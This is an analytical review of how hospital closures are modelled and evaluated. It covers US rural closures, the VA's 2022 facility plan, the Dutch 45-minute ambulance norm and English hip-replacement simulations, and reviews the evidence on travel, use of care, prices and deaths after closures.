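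The 2017 study also found that the four states could close hospitals one at a time for efficiency and still end up with the best possible network, at least for closures of up to 10 percent. This is useful because real closures happen one at a time, and that does not always lead to the best network. Suppose three towns lie 10 miles apart on one road, with 1,000 people in each end town and 900 in the middle one. If one hospital must close, choosing the middle one adds the least travel, 9,000 person-miles. If a second must close later, only an end hospital is left, and the total rises to 29,000. A planner who knew from the start that two would close would have kept the middle hospital, for a total of 20,000.

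The optimal choice is a best case because any other selection of the same number of closures does at least as much damage on the measure that the model optimizes. The model selects the hospitals that patients can most easily do without, whereas real closures mostly follow insolvency. *176 Rural Hospital Closures*, an archived edition of the Sheps Center's list, includes critical access hospitals in Patrick County, Virginia, and Graceville, Florida, among those that closed in 2017 and kept no services.

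Insolvency tends to close the same kinds of hospitals an optimizer would, because rural hospitals near cities are more likely to fail. Volkov and colleagues also found that the hospitals that closed or converted held a smaller share of their county's beds than those that stayed open (66 percent versus 84 percent). But more than a quarter of the closures and conversions were in counties with no urban neighbor, where the next hospital is likely to be farther away. Measuring how much access the four states lost by closing the wrong hospitals would require comparing the closures with the model's choices, hospital by hospital.

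### The veterans' plan of 2022

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for about nine million enrolled veterans, so it can choose where its facilities go. A 2018 law required it to assess the whole network and send proposals to an independent commission. Between December 2018 and January 2022, VA compared the supply of care with expected demand in 96 regional markets. It published 1,433 recommendations in March 2022.

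The demand figures came from VA's own projection model, which used 2017 and later 2019 as its base year. VA (2022) projected that demand for outpatient care would grow by nearly 50 percent by 2029, and that demand for inpatient medical and surgical care would fall in 13 of its 18 regions. The planners divided most future care between VA facilities and private providers in the same proportions as in the base year. If veterans in some area had gone to private doctors in 2019 because the local VA clinic was short of staff, the projection would have counted that shortage as lower future demand for the clinic.

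Each market's plan then had to satisfy six criteria: demand, access, quality, cost-effectiveness, sustainability, and VA's duties in teaching, research and emergencies. VA checked access separately for several groups, including rural veterans and those over 65. All the published plans passed, but this is weak evidence that they were good, because VA revised any plan that failed.

VA predicted that more veterans would live near its services:

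| Service | Drive limit | Enrollees within limit before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 30 minutes | 7.16 million | 7.31 million | +2.0% |
| Outpatient mental health care | 30 minutes | 7.03 million | 7.22 million | +2.7% |
| Outpatient specialty care | 60 minutes | 7.63 million | 8.01 million | +5.0% |
| Inpatient medical care | 60 minutes | 5.71 million | 5.84 million | +2.3% |

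The gain in inpatient access in the last row depends heavily on partnerships and could easily have become a loss without them. The number of VA's own facilities with inpatient medical care would fall from 127 to 90, while the number of sites where VA would provide it with a partner would rise from 7 to 50. VA acknowledged that it might need new laws to set up some of the partnerships.

*VA Health Care* (2023), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, counted 540 recommendations about facilities, including 157 closures and 164 new sites. Of the closures, 139 were outpatient clinics and 16 were medical centers. Some clinics would have closed because a larger VA site was due to open nearby.

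The audit also reported that VA recommended closure for 60 percent of rural facilities (58 of 97) and 35 percent of urban ones (95 of 274). These percentages cover only existing facilities for which VA recommended some change. VA proposed closing about 12 percent of all 1,257 facilities it reviewed.

Some of the gap probably reflects the types of facility in each area. Medical centers received 80 of the 83 updates, while VA mostly closed or replaced clinics. If rural facilities are mainly clinics, their closure share would be high even if VA had treated each type of facility the same way everywhere. The percentages also leave out new sites, because VA had not specified their locations. VA expected about 265,000 more rural enrollees to live within an hour of its specialty care.

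The more serious weakness was in the data on care that VA buys from private providers. Veterans qualify for private care if the average drive to a VA provider is too long, or if the next appointment is more than 20 days away for primary care or 28 for specialty care. VA's predicted gains counted only driving time. For private care, the planners had estimates of capacity and counts of authorizations, but no data on waiting times, the total number of appointments or their cost. This gap mattered most in rural areas, because VA chose private providers for 19 percent of the services it proposed to move out of rural facilities, compared with 7 percent for urban facilities.

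GAO's *VA Health Care* (2022), an audit published just before the recommendations, found gaps in the data on private care. It also found that the planners had not collected information on data quality and had relied on the offices that ran each database. VA's inspector general checked specialty care records at ten facilities and found that coding errors had overstated the workload. VA replied that its regional directors had certified the data as an acceptable foundation and that no recommendation was based on a single figure alone.

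The commission that was supposed to examine the plan never met. In June 2022 a bipartisan group of senators refused to hold confirmation hearings for its nominees, saying the plan would put both rural and urban veterans at a disadvantage. The public hearings required by law therefore never happened, and the plan as a whole never took effect, so its access forecasts remain untested. According to GAO, VA expected to finish its next four-yearly assessment by spring 2026, but in March 2026 its leaders were still reviewing the method, which they estimated would be ready by September.

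### The Dutch 45-minute model

In the Netherlands, a model of ambulance journeys has legal consequences. Under the 45-minute norm, an emergency department should in principle stay open if closing it would leave more residents unable to reach one by ambulance within 45 minutes of the call. The national public health institute, RIVM, uses the model to calculate every year which departments the norm protects.

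RIVM's *Bereikbaarheidsanalyse SEH's en acute verloskunde 2025* describes the steps. RIVM first surveyed hospitals and ambulance services, and found 76 emergency departments open day and night and 221 ambulance stations with crews around the clock. For each place, the model adds up:

- 3 minutes to take the call and set off;
- the emergency drive from the station to the patient;
- 5 minutes to get the patient into the ambulance;
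- the emergency drive to the nearest department.

RIVM then calls a department "sensitive" if closing it would leave more residents beyond 45 minutes. For example, a village 12 minutes from an ambulance station and 20 minutes from a hospital has a total of 40 minutes. If that hospital closes and the next is 30 minutes away, the total becomes 50, so the hospital is sensitive.

In 2025 the model put 99.7 percent of residents within 45 minutes. Most of the other 61,800 lived on the northern islands or in parts of Zeeland and Groningen. Of the 76 departments, 29 were sensitive. Closing the one in Den Helder would push 78,900 people past the limit, compared with about 100 for the one at the BovenIJ hospital in Amsterdam. According to *Kwalitatief goede acute ziekenhuiszorg voor iedereen bereikbaar* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), a paper by health ministry officials, the norm determines which hospitals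 are eligible for a subsidy to keep their departments available. It also requires sensitive hospitals to do everything reasonable to avoid closing them. This yes-or-no test is easy to enforce, but it gives Den Helder and BovenIJ the same label.

The result also depends on where ambulances wait. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of people who would lose 45-minute access if the hospital in Hoorn closed its emergency department fell from 50,400 to 26,200. RIVM attributes the year's shifts largely to changes in ambulance stations. A hospital can therefore lose much of its measured importance without changing at all. This is fair if the ambulances really are closer, because patients will reach another department sooner. But the model assumes that ambulances always leave from fixed stations with crews around the clock. In practice, dispatchers move vehicles around the region, and traffic and weather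 change driving times.

RIVM states that its model does not consider the number of beds or the temporary admission stops that hospitals impose when they are full. Two emergency departments closed in 2024, one in Amsterdam and one in Sittard-Geleen, and neither had been on the sensitive list. In the next calculation, the number of people beyond 45 minutes fell from 62,900 to 61,800 because remote areas had lost population and some ambulance stations had changed. Access had therefore improved slightly by the 45-minute norm, but the model does not show whether the remaining departments coped with the extra patients.

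The test also assesses departments one at a time. If two neighboring hospitals each cover for the other, neither counts as sensitive, although closing both could leave thousands of people too far away. Recalculating every year reveals the problem if the second closure comes later, because the remaining hospital will then be sensitive.

The Dutch government wrote to parliament in June 2023 about replacing the norm. Parliament declared the matter controversial, so the caretaker government had to leave it to its successor. Ministry officials set out five options in March 2024. One was to keep the current rules. The other four differed in whether they concentrated scarce staff or kept care close to home, and in whether decisions would be made nationally or regionally.

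Their paper also points to a mismatch between what the norm measures and where some patients are treated. The norm measures the drive to the nearest emergency department, but ambulances may take patients with a stroke, a heart attack or multiple injuries elsewhere. There is broad agreement that these patients need specialist centers, and the Netherlands has already concentrated most of this care. The officials found the hardest choices in a middle group, about three-quarters of acute hospital patients, with problems such as abdominal pain, confusion or a broken hip. Some of these patients need expertise most, while for others a nearby hospital with close links to local doctors and carers matters more. A 45-minute limit does not help much in deciding where to treat them.

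### Closing an English hip-replacement department

The Dutch model represents a hospital only by its location. *Hospital closure in urban and rural areas and patients' welfare* (Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues, 2024) adds quality of care, and uses patients' choices to estimate how much distance and quality matter to them. Its data cover 170,916 people who had a planned hip replacement paid for by the English National Health Service at 228 hospitals between April 2010 and March 2013. These patients could choose any hospital. If many of them pass a nearby hospital to reach a better one, that is evidence in the model that they value quality enough to travel for it.

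The researchers estimated the probability that each patient would choose each hospital, given its distance, quality and waiting times. They then removed one hospital and recalculated. If $P_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ would have chosen the closed hospital, the patient's loss is

$$\Delta_i = \ln\left(\frac{1}{1 - P_i}\right)$$

Patients who would almost never have gone to the closed hospital lose almost nothing, and the loss grows quickly as $P_i$ approaches 1. The researchers divided this loss by patients' dislike of each extra kilometer to express it as a distance. By this measure, the closure is equivalent to about half a kilometer of extra travel for a patient with a 10 percent chance of using the hospital, 3.4 kilometers at 50 percent, and about 11 at 90 percent.

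The eight simulated closures removed the worst urban and the worst rural hospital on each of four quality measures. The table gives average results, in kilometers, for patients who had used the closed hospital.

| Worst hospital by | Urban: extra travel | Urban: loss | Rural: extra travel | Rural: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health gain after surgery | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Emergency readmissions | 7.0 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
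| Repeat operations | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 2.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 10.3 |

Patients traveled 17.4 kilometers on average before any closure, so the largest loss was equivalent to more than half of a typical trip. Rural patients lost more in three of the four comparisons. Three of the four rural hospitals had no rival within 30 kilometers, while every urban one had at least four.

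Closures often improved some quality measures and worsened others. Closing the urban hospital with the most readmissions cut its patients' expected readmission rate from 9.8 to 7.4 percent, but it also reduced their expected health gain and raised their expected risk of death. Closing the rural hospital with the most repeat operations improved all four measures. A regulator who closed the worst hospital on one measure might therefore improve or worsen the others.

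Ranking hospitals on rare events is also unreliable. The urban hospital with the highest death rate had only 136 patients in the data, so one death would add 0.7 percentage points to its rate. Closing the rural hospital with the highest rate would have prevented between one and two deaths among its 732 patients over three years, if that rate was not due to chance.

Another problem with this approach is that patients can act only on what they know. A hospital whose health gain was one standard deviation better attracted up to 9.8 percent more patients, but one whose death rate was one standard deviation worse lost only 0.7 percent. In the model, closing a dangerous hospital therefore has almost no benefit if its patients did not know it was dangerous. Patients' choices are a proxy for their welfare, and they seem to reflect mortality poorly.

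Gravelle and colleagues also assumed that every patient would get an operation at another hospital, which rules out unmet need, and that the closure would not affect quality or waiting times there. They warn that closing a weak urban hospital makes sense only if nearby hospitals have room for its patients. The method is most credible for planned operations, because delaying them is painful but rarely fatal.

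### Predicting which hospitals will close

Closure-risk models start from hospitals' finances and estimate the probability of closing. Volkov and colleagues used data on 2,064 rural hospitals from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how each hospital characteristic affects the risk at any given time. They did not distinguish complete closures from conversions. Other things equal, for-profit hospitals were three times as likely to close or convert as government ones, and critical access status cut the risk by more than half. For an average hospital, a fall in occupancy from 45 to 38 percent raised the risk from 3.3 to 4.5 percent. The shares of Medicare and Medicaid patients made no clear difference.

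The researchers then sorted hospitals into fifths by predicted risk. The average probability was 0.4 percent in the safest fifth and 13.9 percent in the riskiest, so most hospitals would be expected to stay open even in the riskiest group. They calculated these probabilities for the same hospitals whose data they had used to build the model, so the results show how well it fits past data but do not test its forecasts.

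Volkov and colleagues suggest that their results could help direct funding, but a hospital's risk of closing is different from the harm its closure would do. In the riskiest fifth, 74 percent of hospitals were in counties bordering an urban one, compared with 46 percent in the safest fifth, and the riskiest hospitals had a smaller share of their county's beds. Funding hospitals in order of risk would therefore tend to favor places where patients could go elsewhere. An allocation tool would need to multiply each hospital's risk by an estimate of the harm from its closure, which location models are meant to provide.

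At least one closure-risk model has been checked against later closures. In 2013 George Pink, a health finance researcher at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues flagged 8 percent of rural hospitals as likely to be in serious financial trouble two years later. Their model's inputs included distance to the nearest hospital and local poverty. The flagged hospitals were four times as likely to close as the others, North Carolina Health News (2017) reported. That signal is useful, but it misses most closures, because 8 percent of hospitals with four times the risk of the rest would account for only about a quarter of the total. Pink was more worried about the hospitals in distress than about the closures.

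Financial warnings can also flag too many hospitals. In 2019 the consultants David Mosley and Daniel DeBehnke assessed rural hospitals on measures such as operating margin and days of cash in reserve, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They judged 21 percent of rural hospitals to be at risk of closure, the Kansas City Fed reported. That share of today's rural hospitals would be about 440, whereas the Sheps Center recorded 133 closures and conversions from 2012 to 2023.

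Some planners have combined the two kinds of model. *How far is too far?*, a study of rural Missouri, first identifies hospitals at risk of closure and then maps how much farther residents would have to travel to an emergency room if they closed. It is designed for regional planners to use with local residents. A national analysis of maternity care from August 2026 skips the risk step and models the closure of the nearest rural hospital or its maternity unit. In 14 states, many Medicaid patients would then have to drive an hour or more to the next hospital with inpatient maternity care, according to News From The States' *More rural hospital closures would mean long drives for pregnant women* (2026).

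These mapped distances assume that people use the nearest hospital while it is open. Residents who bypass it already make part of the predicted extra drive, while neighbors who cannot make that drive may go without care once it closes.

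## Travel, use of care and prices after closures

Insurance claims and hospital records show where patients went before and after a closure. The extra travel in those records is usually much less than the extra travel estimated from maps. Maps are still useful because they include residents who never reach a hospital and so don't appear in the records.

### Distances on the map

McCarthy and colleagues mapped 106 rural closures from the 2010s, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported. After those closures, 812,314 people no longer had a hospital within 15 minutes' drive. The number was 474,435 for a 30-minute drive, 85,554 for 45 minutes and about 22,000 for an hour. The count of people who lost access is therefore about 37 times as large with a 15-minute limit as with a 60-minute one. All four counts also miss some people whose drives got longer, such as someone whose drive grew from 16 minutes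 to 29.

A December 2020 GAO report covered 64 rural hospitals that stopped inpatient care between 2013 and 2017. GAO determined each hospital's service area from the home ZIP codes of its Medicare patients, then measured the straight-line distance from the center of that area to the nearest open hospital in 2012 and 2018. The median distance rose from 3.4 to 23.9 miles for general inpatient care and from 3.3 to 24.2 miles for an emergency department. The increase was larger for less common services. For the 11 hospitals that had treated alcohol or drug problems, the median distance to that service rose from 5.5 to 44.6 miles.

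The emergency figure is probably too high for some towns. GAO counted a hospital as open only if it had at least one Medicare inpatient stay that year, so it treated a converted hospital that kept its emergency room as closed. The inpatient figure also looks high next to other estimates. About a third of the hospitals McCarthy and colleagues mapped were more than 20 miles from the next one, so the median was below 20 miles. *Associations between rural hospital closures and acute and post‐acute care access* (Hoffman, Ha and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 17 miles for 32 closures between 2015 and 2017. The three groups used different lists of hospitals, which may explain part of the difference.

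### Distances patients traveled

Hoffman and colleagues also used claims from traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, to follow patients aged 65 and over. After a closure, the average distance from a patient's home ZIP code to the hospital rose 0.29 miles from a baseline of 4.2. The margin of error ran from a fall of 1.1 miles to a rise of 1.6, so the increase can't be distinguished from no change.

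That estimate may be too low because the sample appears to consist of patients treated at hospitals in rural counties. If so, the average would leave out long trips caused by the closure, such as that of a patient who switched to a hospital in a city 40 miles away.

*Changes in surgical quality and access after rural hospital closures* (Mullens, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines Medicare patients who had one of four common operations, such as gallbladder removal or hernia repair. The median trip rose from 13.1 to 16.4 miles for patients whose nearest hospital closed but stayed at about 11 miles for those who lost only their second-nearest hospital, which suggests that the closures caused the increase.

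The largest increase in travel distance comes from a study of injured workers. Bogdan Savych and Olesya Fomenko of the Workers Compensation Research Institute analyzed more than 12 million claims from 29 states for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury on the job (WCRI, 2026). The institute is a nonprofit whose members include employers, insurers and labor organizations. Rural closures lengthened workers' trips to an emergency department by an average of 10.5 miles, according to Risk & Insurance's *Rural Hospital Closures Disrupt Care Access for Injured Workers* (2026). Where the next hospital was at least 20 miles farther away, the trip grew from about 10 miles to 27.

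A news summary on WCRI's site, *Rural hospital closures disrupt care access but not claim costs*, gives a figure of 5 miles. The two figures may measure different things, since the 10.5 miles is how much farther workers "must travel", while the 5 miles describes workers "traveling" farther. If the larger number is the extra distance to the nearest open emergency department and the smaller one is the extra distance workers traveled, then the gap between mapped distance and recorded travel appears within a single study. Neither account confirms this.

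*Impacts of Rural Hospital Closures on North Carolinians* (Marshall and Dollar, 2026) found no statistically significant change in travel after hospitals closed in Davie and Richmond counties in 2017. This was a weak test. The Davie closure was a move to a new building about 12 miles away, and the records end in fiscal year 2018, which leaves little time for patients' habits to change. The inpatient and outpatient data include only planned visits. The emergency room data cover everyone, but travel in the two counties was already following a different trend from the rest of the state before 2017, so Marshall and Dollar advise caution with that result.

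### Why the two distances differ

Many rural patients were already driving past the local hospital. Mullens and colleagues cite earlier research in which two-thirds of rural patients bypassed a nearby hospital for low-risk planned surgery. The hospitals that closed in their own study had performed a median of only seven operations a year across the four types studied. Bypassing is also the norm for cancer surgery and is more common among patients from more rural areas, according to *Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Cancer Surgery in Hospitals That Subsequently Closed* (2026).

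In North Carolina, residents of the five counties that had closures between 2015 and 2018 received nearly 90 percent of their planned inpatient care outside their home county, compared with 48 percent for residents of other counties. The 90 percent includes trips made after the closures, and possibly because of them, so it may overstate how often residents bypassed the local hospital while it was open.

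Averages also combine people affected by a closure with people who were not. In a hypothetical town, 100 people need a hospital in a year. The local hospital is 3 miles away and the next one is 25. Sixty people already drive to the farther hospital, and 40 use the local one. When the local hospital closes, 30 of the 40 make the longer drive and 10 stay home.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
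|---|---|---|---|
| Map distance to the nearest hospital | 3 | 25 | +22 |
| Average recorded trip | 16.2 | 25 | +8.8 |
| Median recorded trip | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Average recorded trip, whole county | 16.2 | 17.0 | +0.8 |

The last row adds 900 patients from elsewhere in the county, who also travel 16.2 miles on average and whose hospitals stay open. The map overstates the change for the 60 people who were already leaving town but is exactly right for the 30 who switched hospitals. The change barely shows in the county average. No row shows that 10 people stopped going to a hospital.

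The dilution can be greater than this. The hospitals studied by Hoffman and colleagues averaged 242 admissions in the year before they closed, down from 521 three years earlier, and their counties averaged 68,000 residents. A county-wide average could change only slightly even if all those patients had a much longer trip.

Location models can also be wrong about where patients go, because they usually assume that everyone from a closed hospital will go to the nearest open one. The 32 closed hospitals had a total of about 7,750 admissions in the year before closure. In the second year after, the hospitals nearest to them had gained only 877, about a ninth as many. Some patients went to other hospitals in the same county, where admissions rose by a third, and others may have gone farther or stayed home. Emergency visits may match the models' assumption more closely. *Rural hospital closures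 affect operations of surrounding hospitals* (Medical Xpress, 2022) describes a Penn State study of 93 hospitals near 53 closures, where emergency visits grew by 10.2 percent in the two years after the closure, compared with 3.6 percent before it.

### Ambulance times

Most ambulance patients have not planned where to be treated, so bypassing should matter less for them than for surgical patients. Alison Davis and SuZanne Troske, economists at the University of Kentucky, found that the average rural ambulance ride rose from 14.2 to 25.1 minutes after a hospital closed. For patients over 64, the ride time nearly doubled, according to KevinMD's *How closing rural hospitals cost patient lives* (2019).

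Miller, James and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of rural hospital closures on emergency medical service response*, found a smaller effect using difference-in-differences. They estimated that closures added 2.6 minutes to the average ride, though this increase was only weakly significant. The evidence was stronger for a 7.2-minute increase in the total time a crew spent on each call. The average time it took an ambulance to reach the patient did not change.

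The estimates of 10.9 and 2.6 minutes come from different data, so the comparison group cannot account for all of the difference between them. It probably accounts for some, because rides may already have been getting longer in places where services were thinning out. Miller and colleagues found larger-than-average effects among the longer rides, which are the ones most likely to matter in a stroke.

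Longer calls also tie up crews. After the hospital in Fort Scott, Kansas, closed, the town had no emergency room for 18 days. During that time, its publicly funded ambulances answered more than 80 calls and drove more than 1,300 miles taking patients to other communities, about 16 miles per call. A county with only one or two ambulances has no cover while they are away. Average response times held steady in the study by Miller and colleagues, which suggests that most places avoided this problem, although rare calls when no crew was free might not show up in an average.

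### Two readings of a fall in visits

Recorded use of care often falls after a closure. GAO compared Medicare patients in areas served by the closed hospitals with those in areas served only by rural hospitals that stayed open. Figures for use of care are medians per 1,000 patients a year, and spending is per person.

| Measure | Closure areas, 2012 | Closure areas, 2017 | Change | Change in other areas |
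|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient visits | 4,264 | 4,048 | −5.1% | +8.9% |
| Emergency room visits | 774 | 741 | −4.2% | +3.7% |
| Inpatient stays | 306 | 277 | −9.5% | −8.0% |
| Visits to doctors and similar providers | 11,769 | 12,319 | +4.7% | +0.4% |
| Medicare spending | $9,943 | $10,245 | +3.0% | +7.2% |

Outpatient and emergency visits fell where hospitals closed and rose elsewhere. Inpatient stays fell by similar amounts in both groups. These comparisons do not show that closures caused the differences, because GAO did not test whether the two groups had the same trends before 2012.

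One interpretation is that the missing visits were wasteful. A nearby emergency room attracts people with sore throats and minor sprains, whom a clinic could treat for less. If the hospital closes and they go to a clinic instead, or get better on their own, the public saves money and loses little. Lower Medicare spending growth in the closure areas is consistent with this interpretation.

The other reading is that patients needed the missing visits and did not get them. Patients in the closure areas were sicker, with higher rates of all ten of the most common chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure. People in worse health would normally be expected to use more care over time. The Medicare savings might then reflect patients going without care they needed.

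Claims totals are equally consistent with both. Several kinds of data could separate them:

- **Records that follow people rather than hospitals.** If patients moved to clinics or doctors' offices, their records should show it.
- **Visits by type of illness.** Almost nobody can ignore a broken hip, so recorded hip fractures should hold steady after a closure. If visits for sore throats fall and visits for chest pain do not, waste is the better explanation. If both fall equally, distance is keeping people away whether or not they need care.
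- **How sick patients are on arrival.** Delay tends to turn a planned hernia repair into an emergency operation.
- **Surveys and death records.** These are the only sources that include people who never sought care.

The evidence from the first kind of data is fairly reassuring. About 30 percent of injured rural workers got emergency care on the day of their injury. After a closure, that share fell by 3.6 percentage points, according to Risk & Insurance. The share who had office visits rose by 2.3 points, and the time from injury to first treatment hardly changed. GAO's figures for visits to doctors and similar providers are similarly reassuring. Bell, Hung and colleagues (2022) found that rural ZIP codes affected by a closure became 4.3 percentage points more likely to have a federally funded community health center within 10 miles. But GAO found that the share of counties with a rural health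 clinic fell from 71 to 62 percent where hospitals closed and rose from 65 to 69 percent elsewhere.

The medical costs of each injured worker's claim, the payments for lost wages and the length of disability also changed little. This is good evidence that closures did little harm to most injured workers' recovery. It applies less well to other patients, because workers' compensation pays the medical bills and, the researchers suggest, employers may have adapted with on-site clinics, nurse phone lines and telemedicine. An 80-year-old with heart failure would not have an employer to provide these services. The study also covered only non-fatal injuries, so it could not detect any effect on deaths.

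Emergency care on the day of injury fell more in isolated places, dropping by 13.6 percentage points, or 45 percent, where the next hospital was at least 20 miles farther away. Some of the workers who went without it probably had injuries that a doctor's office could treat. But a drop this large is hard to explain by less waste alone, because nearly half of emergency visits for work injuries in those areas would have to have been unnecessary.

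Measures of how sick patients were on arrival show little sign that care was delayed. Mullens and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of operations that were unplanned, though their margin of error allows for an increase of up to 3.7 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues found no change in hospital stays that good primary care could have prevented. But the average hospital stay lengthened by about a third of a day, which could mean that patients were sicker or that care was more thorough.

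Hoffman and colleagues also estimated that hospital stays per older resident rose by nearly half after closures. An increase that large is implausible, particularly as GAO found that inpatient stays fell. If it were right, unmet need for hospital care would be a small problem. The researchers treat their results as associations because the groups already differed in a few quarters before the closures.

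### Nursing homes

A closure can also affect care after a hospital stay. About a third of hospitalized Medicare patients go on to a skilled nursing facility or home health care. Medicare generally pays for a skilled nursing facility only after a hospital stay of at least three nights, so an older person who goes without hospital care can also lose that coverage. Home health care has no such requirement.

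Hoffman and colleagues found that the wait between leaving the hospital and starting either kind of care did not change overall, with a margin of error of 1.2 days either way, though patients from racial and ethnic minorities waited longer. Patients did not need more help with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing when care began. Because these results cover only people who had a hospital stay first, they cannot show whether closures reduced the number who qualified for a skilled nursing facility.

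### When the missing patients matter most

Marshall and Dollar state this problem most strongly. They warn several times that their North Carolina data include only patients who received care, and they call those who went without "the patients we cannot see". The state has no system for tracking people who go without care after a closure, and they recommend building one.

They believe the group is "not small", partly because of a study by Andreyeva and colleagues (2022) of commercially insured adults in rural Texas. After closures, these patients made fewer outpatient and emergency visits, but total spending on their care did not fall. Spending should have fallen if the missing visits had been pure waste, and also if they had been purely unmet need, at least until untreated illness led to expensive care. The remaining visits may have become more expensive, either because patients were sicker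 or because the hospitals they now used charged more.

### Prices at the surviving hospitals

In a 2025 study of 54 rural hospitals that closed between 2014 and 2018, Caitlin Carroll and Jessica Chang used commercial insurance claims to track inpatient prices at the three nearest surviving hospitals from 2012 to 2022. Prices there rose by 3.6 percent, or about $500 a stay, compared with hospitals unaffected by a closure (McDill, 2025, *Rural hospital closures led to higher prices at nearby 'surviving' hospitals*). The increase reached 6.3 percent three to four years after the closure, probably because insurers and hospitals set prices in contracts that last several years. A review one year after a closure would therefore miss much of the effect.

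After rural hospitals closed, price increases at nearby hospitals were largest where the hospital belonged to a larger system or had few competitors, according to the University of Minnesota's *Rural hospital closures led to higher prices at nearby hospitals*. This pattern suggests that bargaining power drove the increases. Insurers negotiate by threatening to send patients elsewhere, and this threat weakens when the alternative closes. The higher prices also apply to patients who had never used the closed hospital. A closure could instead have lowered prices, because a half-empty hospital that takes in a closed neighbor's patients can spread its fixed costs over more stays and could pass on the savings, as The Source's *Academic Articles & Reports Roundup* (2025) notes.

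The closed hospitals had charged less than those nearby. The Health Care Cost Institute's *Rural Hospitals Struggle for Financial Viability* (2026) gives their average price as $13,071 a stay, compared with $13,962 at the three nearest hospitals that stayed open, a gap of about 6 percent. Its text puts the gap at 15 percent, which is closer to the difference from the fourth- and fifth-nearest hospitals, where the average was $15,531. Low prices may be part of the reason these hospitals failed, in which case insolvency removes the hospitals that charge insurers least.

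These results matter for any model that estimates the savings from a closure. Suppose the closed hospital had $n_c$ commercially insured stays a year at price $p_c$, and its neighbors had $n_s$ stays at price $p_s$. If all the patients move and the neighbors' price rises by a fraction $g$, the yearly bill for insurers and patients rises by

$$\Delta = n_c\,(p_s - p_c) + g\, p_s\,(n_c + n_s)$$

A model with one fixed price for all hospitals leaves out both terms. Giving each hospital its own fixed price adds the first term but not the second, which is usually larger because it applies to everyone.

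With the institute's prices and invented patient numbers of 200 stays at the closed hospital and 2,000 at its neighbors, the first term is about $178,000. The second term is about $1.1 million if the increase is 3.6 percent, which brings the total to $1.28 million a year. If the increase reaches 6.3 percent, the total rises to $2.1 million. If a planner had forecast that closing the hospital would save $2 million a year in running costs, commercial insurers and their customers would at first pay extra costs equal to about two-thirds of that saving, and later all of it.

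The $2 million in running costs would still be a real saving, because the staff and equipment could be used elsewhere. Higher prices move money from insurers, employers and patients to the surviving hospitals, and do not by themselves use up more resources. Some of that money may help a struggling hospital nearby stay open. But if the purpose of the closure was to make care cheaper for those who pay for it, a model that assumes fixed prices overstates the benefit.

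The price increase is limited to patients with commercial insurance. Medicare sets its own rates, so a surviving hospital cannot use its stronger bargaining position to charge Medicare more. In towns where most patients are on Medicare, the price increase would offset a smaller share of the savings.

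## Deaths after hospital closures

A closure that saves money may still be a bad decision if more patients die. Closures could increase deaths by delaying urgent treatment, or reduce them by moving patients to better hospitals. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues judged the evidence on deaths to be mixed, and later studies have not settled the question.

Researchers cannot assign closures at random, so they rely on natural experiments, comparing patients who lost a hospital with similar patients who did not. Their results differ partly because the studies vary in which deaths and which patients they count. Several studies also cover so few closures that they could detect only a large effect.

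### Sixteen rural closures in California

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from California, where Gujral and Basu (2019), in *Impact of Rural and Urban Hospital Closures on Inpatient Mortality*, identified 92 hospitals that closed between 1995 and 2011, 16 of them rural. They counted a hospital as closed once it admitted ten or fewer general acute patients a year, so their list can include hospitals that converted to other services.

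The sample was 2.7 million hospital admissions for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), stroke, heart attack, and asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The outcome was whether the patient died before leaving the hospital. The comparison group lived in hospital service areas where no hospital had closed. A hospital service area is a cluster of ZIP codes whose residents tend to use the same hospitals.

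Gujral and Basu revised the paper in June 2020, and the estimate for rural closures grew by more than half. The table gives changes in the death rate in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Closures | August 2019 version | June 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | +0.46 (0.07 to 0.85) | +0.78 (0.29 to 1.27) |
| Urban | +0.09 (−0.13 to 0.31) | −0.14 (−0.41 to 0.13) |
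| All together | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) | +0.16 (−0.13 to 0.45) |

The rural estimate is a 5.9 percent increase in deaths in the first version and 8.7 percent in the revision. In the first version, about 115,000 admissions came from areas that had already lost a rural hospital, so a rise of 0.46 percentage points in the death rate would mean roughly 530 more deaths in hospital.

The revision includes about 310,000 more admissions. The first version left out ZIP codes and hospitals with fewer than 2,000 of these admissions, which would exclude many remote places. If the revision restored some of them, that might explain why the estimate rose. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so either estimate is a fair summary.

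The bottom row shows how easily a rural effect can disappear in a combined figure. In the first version, only about one in eleven admissions after a closure followed a rural closure, so a rise of 0.46 points in that group adds about 0.04 points to the combined figure, far less than its margin of error.

### What the California estimate includes

In simplified form, Gujral and Basu's model gives the probability that a patient dies in hospital as

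$$P(\text{death}) = F(\beta_R R + \beta_U U + \gamma X + H + T)$$

Here $R$ equals 1 if the patient's home area has already lost a rural hospital, and $U$ equals 1 if it has already lost an urban one. $X$ includes the patient's age, illnesses and insurance, and features of the hospital and the area. $H$ is a constant for each treating hospital, $T$ is a constant for each year, and $F$ turns the total into a probability. The effect of a rural closure comes from $\beta_R$.

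The model includes $H$ to separate lasting differences in quality between hospitals from the effect of closures. But this also excludes from the estimate the main benefit that supporters of closures expect, which is that patients move to better hospitals. Suppose a patient moves from a hospital where 10 percent of such patients die to one where 8 percent do, and the longer drive adds 1 percentage point of risk. The patient's risk falls from 10 to 9 percent, but because $H$ absorbs the 2-point improvement, the estimated effect of the closure is a 1-point increase in risk.

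A check in the 2020 revision suggests this problem was small in California. Gujral and Basu repeated the analysis for patients from areas that had at least one rural hospital. They had to leave out $H$ because the sample was smaller, and they still found that rural closures raised deaths by 8.8 percent. If many patients had moved to much better hospitals, the estimate should have shrunk.

The outcome measure also excludes deaths at home or in an ambulance, so the estimate leaves out what may be the worst result of a longer drive. Gujral and Basu call their results conservative partly for this reason.

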